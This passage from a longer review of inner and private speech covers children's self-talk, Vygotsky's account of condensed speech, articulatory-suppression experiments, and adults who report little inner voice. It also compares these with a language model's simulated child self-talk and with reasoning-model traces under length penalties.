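All of these patterns are compatible with private speech merely accompanying effort. A child who is thinking hard may talk more, just as they may frown more, even if neither helps.

Studies comparing children's private speech with their success on tasks conflict, so they don't settle whether the speech helps. Fernyhough and Fradley found that children who used more self-regulatory speech did better on puzzles in the same session, but not in a later one. In 1986, however, Berk found little or no link with current performance, and in 1990 Bivens and Berk linked private speech to later improvement. Defenders of Vygotsky can explain both results by arguing that difficult work produces both talk and mistakes, which hides any benefit until the child has mastered the task. That may be right, but a theory that can explain a positive, absent or delayed correlation gets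 little support from any of them.

Other differences between children could also explain why those who talk to themselves do better. In a study by Klein that Kohlberg and colleagues describe, children who finished a puzzle had made more than twice as many relevant remarks as children who did not. Kohlberg and colleagues point out that children who care more about the puzzle might both talk about it more and solve it more often. Silence is just as hard to interpret. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough warn that a quiet child might be using inner speech all the time, and that one who talks constantly might not have internalised it yet.

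Doebel and colleagues found that children who whispered or muttered did better at one task, in which they saw three pictures one after another, waited eight seconds and then had to point to them in the original order. The correlation between covert talk and accuracy was 0.33. General talkativeness can't explain this, because children whose parents rated them as talkative used more overt self-talk but were no better at the tasks. There was no link between covert talk and performance on the Tower of London or the attention task, where children could look again at what they needed. This is the pattern one would expect if the words served as a workspace. Once the pictures have changed places on the screen, the child has to remember the order, and silently repeating a list is a convenient way to do that.

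Experiments that change the talk are more informative. Kohlberg and colleagues describe one in which Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967) took children who did not repeat a list to themselves and briefly taught them to. Their recall rose almost to the level of children who already rehearsed, but the newly trained children stopped rehearsing when the experimenters later left the choice to them. So rehearsal helps with remembering a list, and children may be able to rehearse before they think of doing it. The benefit doesn't automatically extend to talk that guides behaviour. Diaz and Berk (1995), in *A Vygotskian critique of self-instructional training*, write that programmes teaching impulsive children to instruct themselves have repeatedly failed to improve self-control or schoolwork. Experimenters can also test for a benefit by stopping children from using words during a task.

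### How speech shortens as it goes inward

The behaviourist John B. Watson thought that children simply talk more and more quietly until the speech is silent. Vygotsky thought that the speech also changes its form. His best-known example is a group of people waiting for the B tram. When it appears, someone says "coming" or just "B" instead of a full sentence, because everyone already knows the topic and the speaker needs to supply only what is new.

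Because a person talking to themselves always knows the topic, Vygotsky expected self-talk to drop the subject of the sentence and keep the predicate, which is what is being said about the subject. A child working on the Tower of London puzzle might start with "I have to put the red ball on the tall stick" and end up with "tall stick". Vygotsky also thought that words in inner speech take on private associations and sometimes fuse into new compounds, so another person might not understand even a complete record of them.

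Vygotsky's evidence came from speech he could hear. At three, children's private speech was almost the same as their speech to others, but by seven it was much harder to follow, and they almost always shortened it by dropping the subject and keeping the predicate. This result is hard to reconcile with Piaget's theory, because if private speech is a failure to consider the listener, it should become clearer as children get better at considering listeners. Vygotsky then concluded that fully developed inner speech consists only of predicates. That conclusion is much less secure, because it extends a pattern in audible speech to speech that nobody can observe. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* describes Fernyhough's more flexible version, in which development makes condensed speech possible and adults move between condensed, expanded and audible forms as the task requires.

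The words a fragment can leave out should also depend on its purpose. Someone adding 47 and 38 can shorten "I now carry the one to the tens column" to "carry one", or even "one", but they can't drop "one" if the word keeps the carried digit in mind. A self-cueing phrase could shrink further, since any sound that reliably reminds the person of the rule would do.

Writing is at the other extreme. The reader can't see the tram stop, so the writer has to spell out the topic. Vygotsky called written speech the most expanded form of language, and it is also most of what language models learn from.

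### Private speech from a language model

In *Private speech*, Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026) asked whether a language model would talk to itself as children do. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning trace, because developers train reasoning models to produce step-by-step text anyway. The prompt told the model that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with toy blocks on the floor. In each of eight runs, the model produced 20 short replies, with its earlier replies added to the input. After removing descriptions of actions, such as walking over to the blocks, Liang and colleagues had 509 utterances, including "Ooo, blocky!"

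Two researchers sorted these into ten categories that psychologists had developed for children, such as plans, commands to oneself and descriptions of the surroundings, and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Liang and colleagues then correlated the model's percentages in these categories with those from two studies of children.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and 32 children in a structured building task (2003) | 0.01 |
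| GPT-4o and 18 Turkish children in free play (2021) | 0.93 |
| The two groups of children | 0.13 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the type of task affects the content of private speech more than whether the speaker is a child or GPT-4o does. In the 2003 study, the children had a specific goal, such as copying a model, and an adult helped them. In the 2021 study, the children played freely, which is closer to the scene in the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups of children also differed in country and language, and both groups were small.

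The 0.93 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because one large category can produce a high correlation by itself. Descriptions of the surroundings and the task made up 48.8% of GPT-4o's utterances and were also very common among the Turkish children. If two speakers each devote half of their remarks to description and spread the other half evenly over five of the remaining nine categories, with only one of those five in common, their correlation is still 0.80. GPT-4o's speech also differed clearly from the children's, with more encouragement and evaluation than either group produced and nothing in the "other" category, which includes off-topic remarks and accounted for 20.6% of the children's speech in the 2003 study.

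A larger problem is that the model had no blocks, so its words could not help it build anything. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the utterances may echo stories about children in the training data, and they attribute the many descriptions to writers' habit of setting a scene for readers who can't see it. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can write convincing dialogue for a child playing alone, but because the model did not change during the study, it can't show private speech developing.

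In a smaller exploratory test, Liang and colleagues tried to avoid prompting for self-talk. They asked an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, to recall lists of 100, 200 or 300 items. It sometimes added remarks such as "as best you can", which did not appear with lists of seven. They compare this to children talking more when a task is hard. But a model trained to continue text may also produce stray phrases when it loses track of a long list. The researchers did not test whether the remarks improved the model's recall.

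### Terse and odd traces

Reasoning models are a closer comparison, because their reasoning text can affect whether they get the answer right, and training changes that text over time. If it changed as children's self-talk does, it would lose its explanatory wording and keep what is needed for the next step.

The best-known case, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, only partly fits Vygotsky's account, in which speech becomes obscure because it contracts. R1-Zero's traces grew longer during training, but they were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, a problem DeepSeek addressed in the later R1. A trace can therefore become harder for an outside reader to follow even as it gets longer.

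A penalty for length creates a pressure more like the one Vygotsky had in mind. Take two correct traces for the same question, one of 100 tokens and one of 20. If only correctness counts, both earn a reward of 1 and the training has no reason to prefer either. Now subtract 0.002 for each token. The rewards become 0.80 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Under DeepSeek's formula, the advantages are

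long trace: (0.80 − 0.88) / 0.08 = −1
short trace: (0.96 − 0.88) / 0.08 = +1.

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny penalty produces a strong preference for the shorter trace when both answers are right. If some traces in the group are wrong, correctness again matters more than length. Training therefore tends to shorten the trace without removing words the model needs to reach the answer.

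The question remains in the model's input, so the network can look up the topic at every step, much as people at a tram stop can all see the tram. A result it has just worked out may be recorded only in the text. When the trace for an addition problem gets shorter, "Now let me add the tens" should therefore disappear before the carried 1 does. To that extent, a terse trace could resemble condensed inner speech because in both cases the "listener" already has the context.

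Odd wording is harder to interpret. A strange word might have acquired a private use that later steps depend on, like the personal meanings Vygotsky described. Or it might do nothing and persist only because it happened to occur in successful traces. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by editing the trace. Expanding a fragment into a full sentence should not change the answer if the fragment was merely condensed, and deleting it should cause errors if it carried a needed result. If deleting a word has no effect, the word probably had no function.

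Children's self-talk and models' chains of thought develop differently, even where they look alike. A child learns to talk with people who are in the same room and can see the same blocks, and shortens that talk when talking to themselves. A model starts from finished text, much of which people wrote and revised for strangers. That text usually leaves out the false starts and muttering behind it, so a model has had far fewer examples of people talking to themselves than of people explaining themselves to others.

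## Experiments that block inner speech

Children who mutter during a memory task tend to remember more, but this doesn't show that the muttering helps them. To find out, researchers can use articulatory suppression, in which people repeat a word such as "Monday" aloud while they work on a task.

### The dual-task method

People may do worse while saying "Monday" because doing two things at once is usually harder than doing one, even if neither involves language. To isolate the effect of losing inner speech, researchers need a control condition with a second task that is just as distracting but leaves speech free, usually tapping a foot at the same pace. Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, checked this choice with a picture-matching test that they assumed to need no words. Suppression and foot tapping affected adults' performance equally.

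A good experiment also varies the main task, so that words should matter more in one version than in the other. Suppose people work through a list of additions and then a list that alternates between addition and subtraction. With invented times, the results might look like this:

| List | With foot tapping | With suppression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions only | 30 s | 32 s | 2 s |
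| Alternating | 40 s | 50 s | 10 s |

The 2 seconds could mean only that saying "Monday" is a little more distracting than tapping. The other 8 seconds need a different explanation, because they appear only when people have to alternate. People may use words to keep track of which operation comes next, or the alternating list may be harder, and any distraction does more damage to a harder task. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenter can add a second task that is much more distracting than either tapping or saying "Monday".

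### Switching between adding and subtracting

Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam (2001), in *Working memory and the control of action*, ran seven experiments of this kind. People were slower on lists that alternated between addition and subtraction than on lists that used one operation. Second tasks that required a lot of attention and control impaired performance on both kinds of list. Suppression, in which people recited the days of the week or the months of the year, mainly impaired the alternating lists. Its effect therefore can't be explained simply by alternating lists being easier to disrupt, since the more demanding tasks impaired both kinds.

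Emerson and Miyake then studied how inner speech helps people switch between addition and subtraction. In their first experiment, suppression sharply increased the switch cost, which is the extra time people need to change operations. They then varied the difficulty of the sums and the cues that told people what to do. Suppression increased the switch cost mainly when no plus or minus sign was on the page. With a sign next to each sum, people could read the operation and didn't have to remind themselves of it.

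This is what we would expect if people use inner speech to cue themselves, and it is some of the best evidence that adults do. Suppression had little effect on lists with a single operation, so people evidently didn't need inner speech for the arithmetic itself. It is less clear that the words serve as a cue rather than a workspace. On an alternating list without signs, people have to remember from one step to the next whether the last operation was addition, much as they would remember a carried digit. Silently saying "subtract" both stores their place in the sequence and cues the next operation.

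*Inner speech sustains predictable task switching* studies this without stopping people from talking to themselves. Electrodes on the throat recorded muscle activity around the larynx while adults did mathematical switching tasks. The recordings showed more inner speech when people had to keep track of the task order themselves. Inner speech was also linked more closely to the mixing cost than to the switch cost. The switch cost compares a sum that follows a different operation with one that follows the same operation. The mixing cost compares repeated operations in a mixed list with the same operations in a single-operation list, so it reflects the effect of having two operations in play even when the operation doesn't change. The words may therefore help people keep both operations in order throughout the list more than they help at the moment of switching. Muscle activity doesn't prove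 that the words had any effect, but together with the suppression results it makes the self-cueing explanation more convincing.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by a feature such as colour or shape and have to work out the rule from being told whether they are right. After a while the rule changes without warning. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* describes an experiment in which Dunbar and Sussman gave this test to healthy adults. Under suppression, people more often kept using the old rule after the first change. This didn't happen when the second task was listening for tones, but that is a weaker control than tapping because it doesn't require continuous movement.

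If people cue themselves with words, those who report little inner speech should switch between tasks more slowly unless they have found another cue.

### Arithmetic and the carried digit

The broadest review of these experiments is *Verbal interference paradigms*, by Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan, published online in 2022. It covers 101 papers on adults, all of which used verbal interference with some form of control. Nedergaard and colleagues found evidence that inner speech plays a role in both task switching and mental arithmetic. They think it provides reminders in task switching and a workspace in arithmetic.

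The effect of suppression depends on what people have to remember, though. Someone adding 47 and 38 in their head has to remember the carried 1, but if the numbers disappear before they finish, they also have to remember the 4, 7, 3 and 8. *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory in mental arithmetic* (Fürst and Hitch, 2000) compared these two situations using longer sums. Suppression made people worse when the numbers had disappeared but not when they stayed in view. The number of carries affected performance when people had to do a second task that kept switching their attention.

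This result counts against the most popular example of inner speech as a workspace. If people needed to say the carried digit to themselves, suppression should have hurt their performance even with the numbers in front of them. They seem to have used words mostly to remember the question. Rehearsal is more useful for that because the question is a string of digits that they have to keep for the whole calculation, while the carry is a single digit that they use almost at once. Words could still hold partial results in longer calculations, where people have to keep track of several at once.

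### Planning in the Tower of London

If words help people remember a sequence of steps, they should also help people plan. Most researchers test this with the Tower of London, the peg puzzle that Fernyhough and Fradley gave to children, often using disks instead of balls. They score planning by counting extra moves or the puzzles solved in the minimum number of moves, and their results conflict.

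Phillips, Wynn and colleagues (1999) reported in *The Role of Memory in the Tower of London Task* that suppression "enhanced performance", while second tasks that demanded more attention, whether verbal or visual, worsened it. Wallace, Peng and Williams (2017), in *Interfering with Inner Speech Selectively Disrupts Problem-Solving*, found that suppression impaired performance. Cheetham and colleagues (2012), in *Visuospatial over verbal demands in predicting Tower of London planning tasks*, found no effect. Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010), in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning*, found different results in two groups of children.

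| Study | Participants | Result under suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips, Wynn and colleagues | 36 adults | Faster, with no more extra moves |
| Cheetham and colleagues | Adults | No effect |
| Wallace and colleagues | 51 adults | 4.67 extra moves, against 3.20 with foot tapping |
| Lidstone and colleagues, first experiment | 30 children aged 7 to 10 | No effect compared with foot tapping |
| Lidstone and colleagues, second experiment | 30 other children aged 7 to 10 | Fewer puzzles solved than with foot tapping |

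The 1999 benefit is smaller than the word "enhanced" suggests. As Lidstone and colleagues point out, suppression made the adults quicker but no more accurate. It mainly shortened the time before the first move on the hardest puzzles, which were too complicated to plan in full. Perhaps people normally spent some of that time talking themselves through plans that wouldn't work. The result is more persuasive because the control condition had no second task. That would usually be a serious flaw, but here it biased the comparison towards finding harm, and the study still found none.

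Wallace and colleagues used a better control and found a small effect. Each person did 12 puzzles while saying "Monday" once a second to suppress inner speech, and 12 while tapping a foot at the same rate. Over each set of 12 puzzles, people made an average of 4.67 excess moves with suppression and 3.20 with tapping, a difference of about one move for every eight puzzles (p = 0.03). Of the 51 people, 32 did worse with suppression, 16 did worse with tapping, and three did equally well in both conditions.

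Wallace and colleagues suggest that the 32 people relied more on inner speech, and report that they were much better at the puzzles while tapping, with 1.47 extra moves against 6.11 for the others. But the method of dividing people practically guarantees such a difference, because anyone who happened to do badly while tapping would end up in the group for whom tapping was worse. The 32 also rated themselves as better at noticing how their behaviour affects other people, but the groups did not differ on the other eight everyday skills, including planning. If the groups were the same, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one difference this strong (p = 0.01) about 9% of the time.

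Lidstone and colleagues attribute their conflicting results to how much the children planned. In the first experiment, the children hardly planned. They made their first move after about three seconds, and took no longer over a five-move puzzle than over a two-move one. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore asked another group to work out the moves in their heads and say how many they would need before showing them. This time suppression made a clear difference (p = 0.003). On four-move puzzles, the children who talked to themselves more while tapping also tended to be the ones whose performance fell more under suppression, with a correlation of 0.47. There was no reliable correlation on puzzles with two, three or five moves. The researchers had predicted a link only at intermediate difficulty, but three moves could have counted as intermediate too.

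The amount of planning doesn't explain the conflict among adults. The adults in the 1999 experiment planned for about 15 seconds before moving and weren't harmed, while Wallace and colleagues gave no instruction to plan and did find harm. Age may explain part of the conflict. Phillips, Gilhooly and colleagues (2003), in *Age, working memory and the Tower of London task*, found that older adults relied more than young ones on both verbal and spatial memory. Young adults may be able to picture a short sequence of moves well enough to do without words. But Wallace's participants were also young, averaging 20 years old, so age can't fully explain the conflict.

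The second experiment with children also changed more than the amount of planning. A child who can't touch the disks has to remember every move as well as choose it, and Lidstone and colleagues accept that this version put a greater load on memory. They reasonably argue that any worthwhile kind of planning involves memory, but the words may have helped the children remember a plan rather than make one. A plan such as "Red there, blue there, green on top" is a list, and there is much stronger evidence that people rehearse lists in words than that they need words to search for a solution.

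### Reasoning about shapes and places

For other kinds of non-verbal reasoning, the evidence is weaker still. Nedergaard and colleagues found 12 studies of such tasks, and only two showed an effect specific to verbal interference. If inner speech played no role in these tasks and each study had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or more studies would show an effect about 12% of the time. Some of the other studies may have been too small to detect a modest effect. But if people generally needed sentences to reason about shapes and patterns, these experiments should have found an effect more often.

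The review is equally discouraging about the room experiment that seemed to support Peter Carruthers's theory that language combines information from separate mental systems. In it, people saw an object hidden in a corner of a rectangular room, turned around with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings, and then looked for the object. The shape of the room narrows the search to two diagonally opposite corners, since both have, say, a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. If one wall is blue, its colour shows which of the two is correct. In the original study, by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), adults often failed to use both clues while repeating speech as they heard it, but managed to while repeating a rhythm.

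Nedergaard and colleagues list six studies that failed to repeat this result. The original result may have depended on the particular room or instructions, or repeating speech may have been harder than repeating a rhythm. Either way, Carruthers's original proposal has lost its best-known evidence. Phrases such as "left of the blue wall" may still help someone remember where to look, but people can apparently combine information about the wall and the room's shape without them.

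Based on the review, inner speech seems to help people remember or sort things that already have convenient names, remind themselves what to do, and keep something in mind during a calculation. It seems to help less with fine visual detail and with things that are hard to name. This is roughly what Andy Clark's view of language as a tool would predict.

### When words get in the way

If inner speech sometimes hinders a task, blocking it should improve performance. Brandimonte, Hitch and Bishop (1992) tested this in *Verbal recoding of visual stimuli impairs mental image transformations*. People memorised pictures and later had to alter them in their minds to discover a new shape. When the pictures were easy to name, people who had repeated an irrelevant sound while memorising did better. The others had presumably remembered the name at the expense of the picture's exact appearance. Repeating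 the sound made no difference with hard-to-name pictures, which had no convenient name to rely on.

Describing something in words can also damage people's memory of it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), who named the effect, showed people a film of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while others did something unrelated. Later, 38% of those who had written a description picked the right man from a set of photographs, compared with 64% of the others.

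The effect is real, but its size depends on when people write the description. In a replication by more than 20 laboratories, published by Alogna and colleagues in 2014, writing the description straight after the film lowered the rate of correct choices by only about 4 percentage points. Writing it 20 minutes later, just before seeing the photographs, lowered the rate by about 16 points. People may end up comparing the photographs with their own description, and a phrase like "short brown hair, square jaw" fits several men in the set. Alternatively, having just struggled to describe the face may make people less willing to choose anyone. Both explanations fit the larger effect when the description came just before the photographs, but only the first means that the words replaced part of the memory.

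Something similar may happen in problem-solving. *When distraction helps* (Ball, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) presents evidence that repeating words aloud can make it easier to solve insight problems, which people tend to solve through a sudden change in how they see the problem. Talking themselves through such a problem step by step may keep people stuck on a wrong approach. This would also fit the results for the hardest Tower of London puzzles, where people under suppression started sooner and did no worse.

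In these experiments, people named pictures even when the names would hurt their performance later. This complicates the view that people use inner speech as an aid when they need it. They seem to name pictures out of habit, because names are usually useful, and they may have little idea beforehand which tasks are the exceptions.

### How far suppression can be trusted

These experiments assume that articulatory suppression is a fair and effective way to block inner speech, but there are reasons to doubt that it is either. De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, examined 147 studies from the previous ten years and found no common standard. Participants repeated anything from "la" to "December" or "California". They spoke aloud, whispered, mouthed the words or repeated them silently, sometimes at a set pace and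 sometimes at their own. Few experimenters used a metronome. Most gave no reason for their choice of word, although a longer word takes more planning to say and a meaningful one may bring up distracting associations. When two studies disagree, the reason may simply be that their participants repeated different words.

A more basic problem is that many experimenters don't measure how well people do the second task. Someone who falls silent for a moment at the hardest step can use inner speech when they need it most, and the experimenter may conclude that speech wasn't needed. Conversely, if people put more effort into saying "Monday" than into tapping, they'll have less attention left for the main task, and the experimenter will wrongly attribute their worse performance to the loss of inner speech.

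In the second experiment by Lidstone and colleagues, the children slipped up in saying "Monday" on 19.6% of puzzles but in tapping on only 8.8%. They also did worse on the puzzles while saying "Monday", so they weren't neglecting the puzzles to get the word right. But the difference in slips suggests that saying "Monday" was harder than tapping, in which case some of the damage may have had nothing to do with language. Suppression also hurt the children about as much on two-move puzzles as on five-move ones. This is a little suspicious, because a two-move plan leaves very little to remember in words, whereas a general distraction could easily affect both. The link between the children's private speech and their losses on four-move puzzles suggests that language did play a part, though it rests on 29 children.

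A harder control task could correct for unequal difficulty, but it may interfere with the main task in its own way. *Insight problem solving is not that special* describes a procedure in which people either count aloud from 2001 to 2005 repeatedly or tap a rectangular pattern on a hidden keyboard with their weaker hand. The tapping is meant to demand as much attention as the counting, but it also requires spatial thinking. In a spatial task such as the Tower of London, tapping may therefore impair performance as much as counting does, which would hide a real effect of blocking speech. Foot tapping avoids that problem but may be too easy. There may be no control task that is equally demanding for every main task. The most convincing experiments are therefore those like the ones on switching, where a small change to the main task (adding a plus or minus sign) greatly reduces the effect of suppression,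 a result that unequal difficulty can't easily explain.

Even a perfectly matched experiment would not show what suppression blocks. If readers need silent articulation to access the sounds of written words, as the phonological loop model implies, suppression should make it very hard to tell whether those words rhyme. Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2017), in *Phonological recoding under articulatory suppression*, had people remember lists of written words and spot rhymes or words that sound the same, with and without suppression. Under suppression, people were more often fooled by pairs such as "give" and "five", which look as though they should rhyme, but they still did far better than chance. Suppression had therefore weakened their access to the sounds without blocking it completely.

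If people can still access the sounds of words while talking, they can probably also access words in more abstract forms. In Grandchamp and colleagues' account of condensed inner speech, the process can stop before a person plans any mouth movements, and it isn't clear why saying "Monday" should prevent that. A positive result from a well-controlled suppression experiment is therefore better evidence than a negative one. The switching experiments show that people use something close to silent speaking to keep track of what to do next. The mostly negative results on shapes and patterns count against the idea that people need to talk themselves through such problems, but they can't rule out that language helps in a form that doesn't involve planning mouth movements. To test that, researchers need to study people whose language itself is damaged.

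## People who report little or no inner speech

Saying "Monday" aloud takes inner speech away for a few minutes from people who are used to having it, but other people say they never had much. Jesse Koski, who lives in Finland, describes what this is like in BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice*. Where someone else might think "Where did I put my keys?", Koski has a sense of something missing, an image of the places at home where the keys could be, and a feeling of dread. If this description is accurate, Koski can work out where to look without using words, but it is hard to know how accurately anyone describes their own thinking.

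### Questionnaires and beepers

Most researchers use questionnaires to measure inner speech. On the Internal Representations Questionnaire, for example, people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that they think about problems "in the form of a conversation with myself". The psychologist Russell Hurlburt uses a slower method called descriptive experience sampling. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random during an ordinary day. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and an interviewer later questions them carefully about it.

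Hurlburt reports that when the same people were studied with both methods, inner speech came out at about 70% by questionnaire and under 20% by sampling. Hurlburt blames the questionnaires, arguing in Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue* that almost everybody thinks they have inner speech all the time and that "people are ignorant about their own inner experience". People answering a questionnaire have to sum up months of experience that they never kept count of, and they may remember thoughts in words more easily than other thoughts. The question can also prompt inner speech, since people will probably use words to consider whether they think in words.

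Some of the gap may come from sampling, though. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) cites earlier sampling studies in which people reported unsymbolized thinking about 22% of the time. One participant was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, but had no words or images of either. Such thoughts might be inner speech without the sound. Even if all of them were, adding 22% to 20% would give 42%, still far below 70%.

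Questionnaires don't agree well with one another either. Gade and Paelecke (2019), in *Talking matters*, planned to combine several scales into one measure of how much inner speech a person has, but dropped the plan because the scales of two questionnaires had an average correlation of only 0.17. A low score may therefore mean only that a person has little inner speech of one kind. For example, someone whose inner speech consists of remarks like "carry one" could honestly deny having conversations with themselves.

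### Nedergaard and Lupyan's four tasks

Nedergaard and Lupyan tested whether people who report little inner speech perform differently. They recruited from 1,037 students and online workers who had already filled in the Internal Representations Questionnaire, inviting those who scored 3.5 or less, or 4.25 or more, on its verbal items. The final sample had 46 people in the lower group and 47 in the higher one, and the groups were similar in age, gender and education. Most people score high on these items, so the lower cut-off was above the midpoint of 3. Someone could therefore qualify for the lower group while agreeing slightly, on average, that they think in words.

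In the first task, people saw five written words one at a time and then typed them in order from memory. Some lists had words that look alike ("rough", "cough", "through") and others had words that sound alike ("bought", "taut", "wart"). In the second task, people saw two pictures, such as a sock and a clock, and judged whether their names rhymed.

In the third task, people added 3 to or subtracted 3 from each number in a list. On some lists they had to alternate between the two operations, cued by a plus or minus sign, by a colour, or not at all. In the fourth task, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

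| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in order, out of 5: unrelated | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words that look alike | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words that sound alike | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct on rhymes with similar spelling | 92% | 84% |
| Correct on rhymes with different spelling | 84% | 78% |
| Correct on pairs that don't rhyme | 98% | 96% |
| Correct when alternating without a cue | 95% | 93% |
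| Time per sum when alternating without a cue | 2.68 s | 2.71 s |

People with less inner speech did worse at recall (p = 0.011) and at rhymes (p = 0.005). The recall difference averages a little over a third of a word per list. The difference in speed on the rhymes could easily be chance (p = 0.42), although BBC Science Focus describes this group as slower. The groups did not differ reliably on the sums. On the silhouettes, both groups took longer to tell two cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog, and the delay was the same in each. Nedergaard and Lupyan had thought that the words "cat" and "dog" might cause this delay, which would have made it smaller in people with less inner speech.

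Afterwards, people reported whether they had talked aloud. In the recall task, 10 of the 47 people with more inner speech had done so, and 13 of the 46 with less. In the rhyme task, the numbers were 23 and 21. Among those who talked aloud, the gap between the groups disappeared in both tasks. This suggests that the group with less inner speech had no general difficulty with words and simply weren't saying them to themselves. It is the least secure of the results, though, because people chose whether to talk, so the talkers may have differed from the others in other ways, and the p-values were only between 0.025 and 0.031.

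Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution about such interactions because the study had low power to detect them. Even a simple difference between the groups had to be about 0.6 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could have missed a modest difference in switching. They also did not preregister the study by publishing their planned analyses in advance. The main recall and rhyme results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing four tasks, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. But each task offered several measures, and without a registered plan it is hard to say how large the correction should be.

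Doebel and colleagues detected silent naming in children from their trouble remembering things whose names sound alike. Nedergaard and Lupyan thought that adults in the lower group might have less of this trouble. But on average, the lower group remembered 0.67 fewer sound-alike words than unrelated words, and the higher group 0.76 fewer. The difference between the groups was not reliable. This suggests that many adults who reported little inner speech were still turning written words into sounds. A few were doing it aloud, but others may have been talking to themselves more than they realised.

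### Why less inner speech need not slow switching

The switching result seems to conflict with the suppression experiments, in which people struggled to alternate between adding and subtracting without plus or minus signs on the page. If people need inner speech to keep track of which operation comes next, those with little of it should have struggled too.

People who report little inner speech need not have the same difficulty as people whose inner speech is suppressed, because suppression blocks a method that people habitually use and gives them little time to find another. People who have gone without much inner speech for years may have other ways to keep track. According to the University of Copenhagen's *People without an inner voice have poorer verbal memory* (2024), some participants tapped their index finger for one type of task and their middle finger for the other. They could tell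 which operation came next from the finger they had last moved, just as they could by saying "subtract" to themselves.

The explanation is plausible, but the switching result is weak evidence for it. Nedergaard and Lupyan had allowed in advance for either outcome. Their lists without cues were also fairly easy. People did them faster than the lists that used colours, so they may have had little need for inner speech. In both groups, people who were better at remembering words tended to be more accurate at switching without a cue. If the lower group had used fingers instead of words, one would expect this link to be weaker there than in the higher group, but it was stronger (correlations of 0.30 to 0.50, compared with 0.16 to 0.30). The comparison involved many correlations, though, so this difference may be due to chance.

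A better test is to suppress inner speech in both kinds of people and see whether this impairs performance less in those who report little. Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues did this with a rhyme task in *Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*. Of their 53 participants, 10 reported no auditory imagery, 14 reported weak imagery and 29 were typical. Suppression slowed all three groups more than foot tapping did, but it reduced accuracy significantly less in the groups with no imagery or weak imagery. The psychologist Bo Yao describes a similar pattern in Gauker's *Symposium on Inner Speech* (2026). In a pilot, 24 people tried to recognise blurred objects as they came into focus, while either repeating "aluminium" or tapping a foot. The effect of suppression on their decisions depended on how verbal they considered their thinking.

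These studies are small and preliminary, and neither involved switching. Pesci and colleagues' interpretation of their result also complicates the finger explanation. They think that people without an audible inner voice judge rhymes using condensed inner speech, which represents the sounds of words without planned mouth movements. If so, these people resist suppression because it doesn't block their kind of inner speech.

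### Inner speech and resisting distraction

Gade and Paelecke tested whether people who use more inner speech are better at ignoring misleading information. They gave 163 people six tasks. In one, people pressed a left or right key according to a shape while ignoring which side of the screen it was on. In another, people reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it. Two more tasks used words or letters, and the last two measured how much worse people did when they switched between tasks.

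Gade and Paelecke expected people who often encourage and evaluate themselves in inner speech to be less distracted. People who scored one standard deviation above average on the scale for this kind of inner speech showed 6 milliseconds less interference from the shape's position and 10 milliseconds less from the extra arrows. Intelligence and working memory did not account for these links. People with more inner speech of any kind showed no sign of lower switch costs, which agrees with Nedergaard and Lupyan's result.

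The evidence that inner speech helps people resist distraction is weak. Eight questionnaire scales and six tasks make 48 possible links, and two or three would be significant by chance alone. Gade and Paelecke highlight four links in the direction they predicted, but their tables contain three others in the opposite direction. For example, people who reported more self-reinforcement, such as praising themselves, were more distracted by the shape's position. The preregistered analysis also failed, because the tasks had too little in common to combine into the planned measures. At most, the results suggest that some kinds of inner speech go with slightly better focus on some tasks.

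### Whether anyone has none

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word "anendophasia" partly to help researchers find one another's work. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that their experiments are an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Lind is clearly right about the experiments, because comparing people who have less inner speech with people who have more cannot show that anyone has none. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that many people in their lower group reported some inner speech.

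Charles Fernyhough also objects to the name. In Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head*, he points out that being in the bottom fifth on one scale is "by no means an absence of inner speech". He also worries that people will mistake a named pattern of experience for a medical condition, when inner experience varies a great deal. Nedergaard thinks the name has already made more people aware of that variation, and that this outweighs the risk.

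In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), Hurlburt distinguishes people with no inner speech at all from people with almost none. He thinks that at least the second group exists and is probably common. He criticizes Nedergaard and Lupyan for treating anendophasia as a construct, which researchers validate by checking whether scores predict performance. He regards it as an experience, which researchers must first describe faithfully. On this view, a poor memory for words does not prove that a person lacks inner speech.

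Hurlburt accepts that it may be impossible in practice to tell "none" from "almost none". If someone has inner speech in 2% of moments, the chance that 50 random beeps all miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. It takes about 150 beeps to bring that chance below 5%. So Lind can be right that nobody has demonstrated a complete absence while Hurlburt is right that near-absence is common. Near-absence matters almost as much as complete absence for understanding what words contribute to thought, because a person who talks inwardly at one beep in fifty is probably not relying on conscious inner speech for most everyday decisions.

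### The "5 to 10 percent" figure

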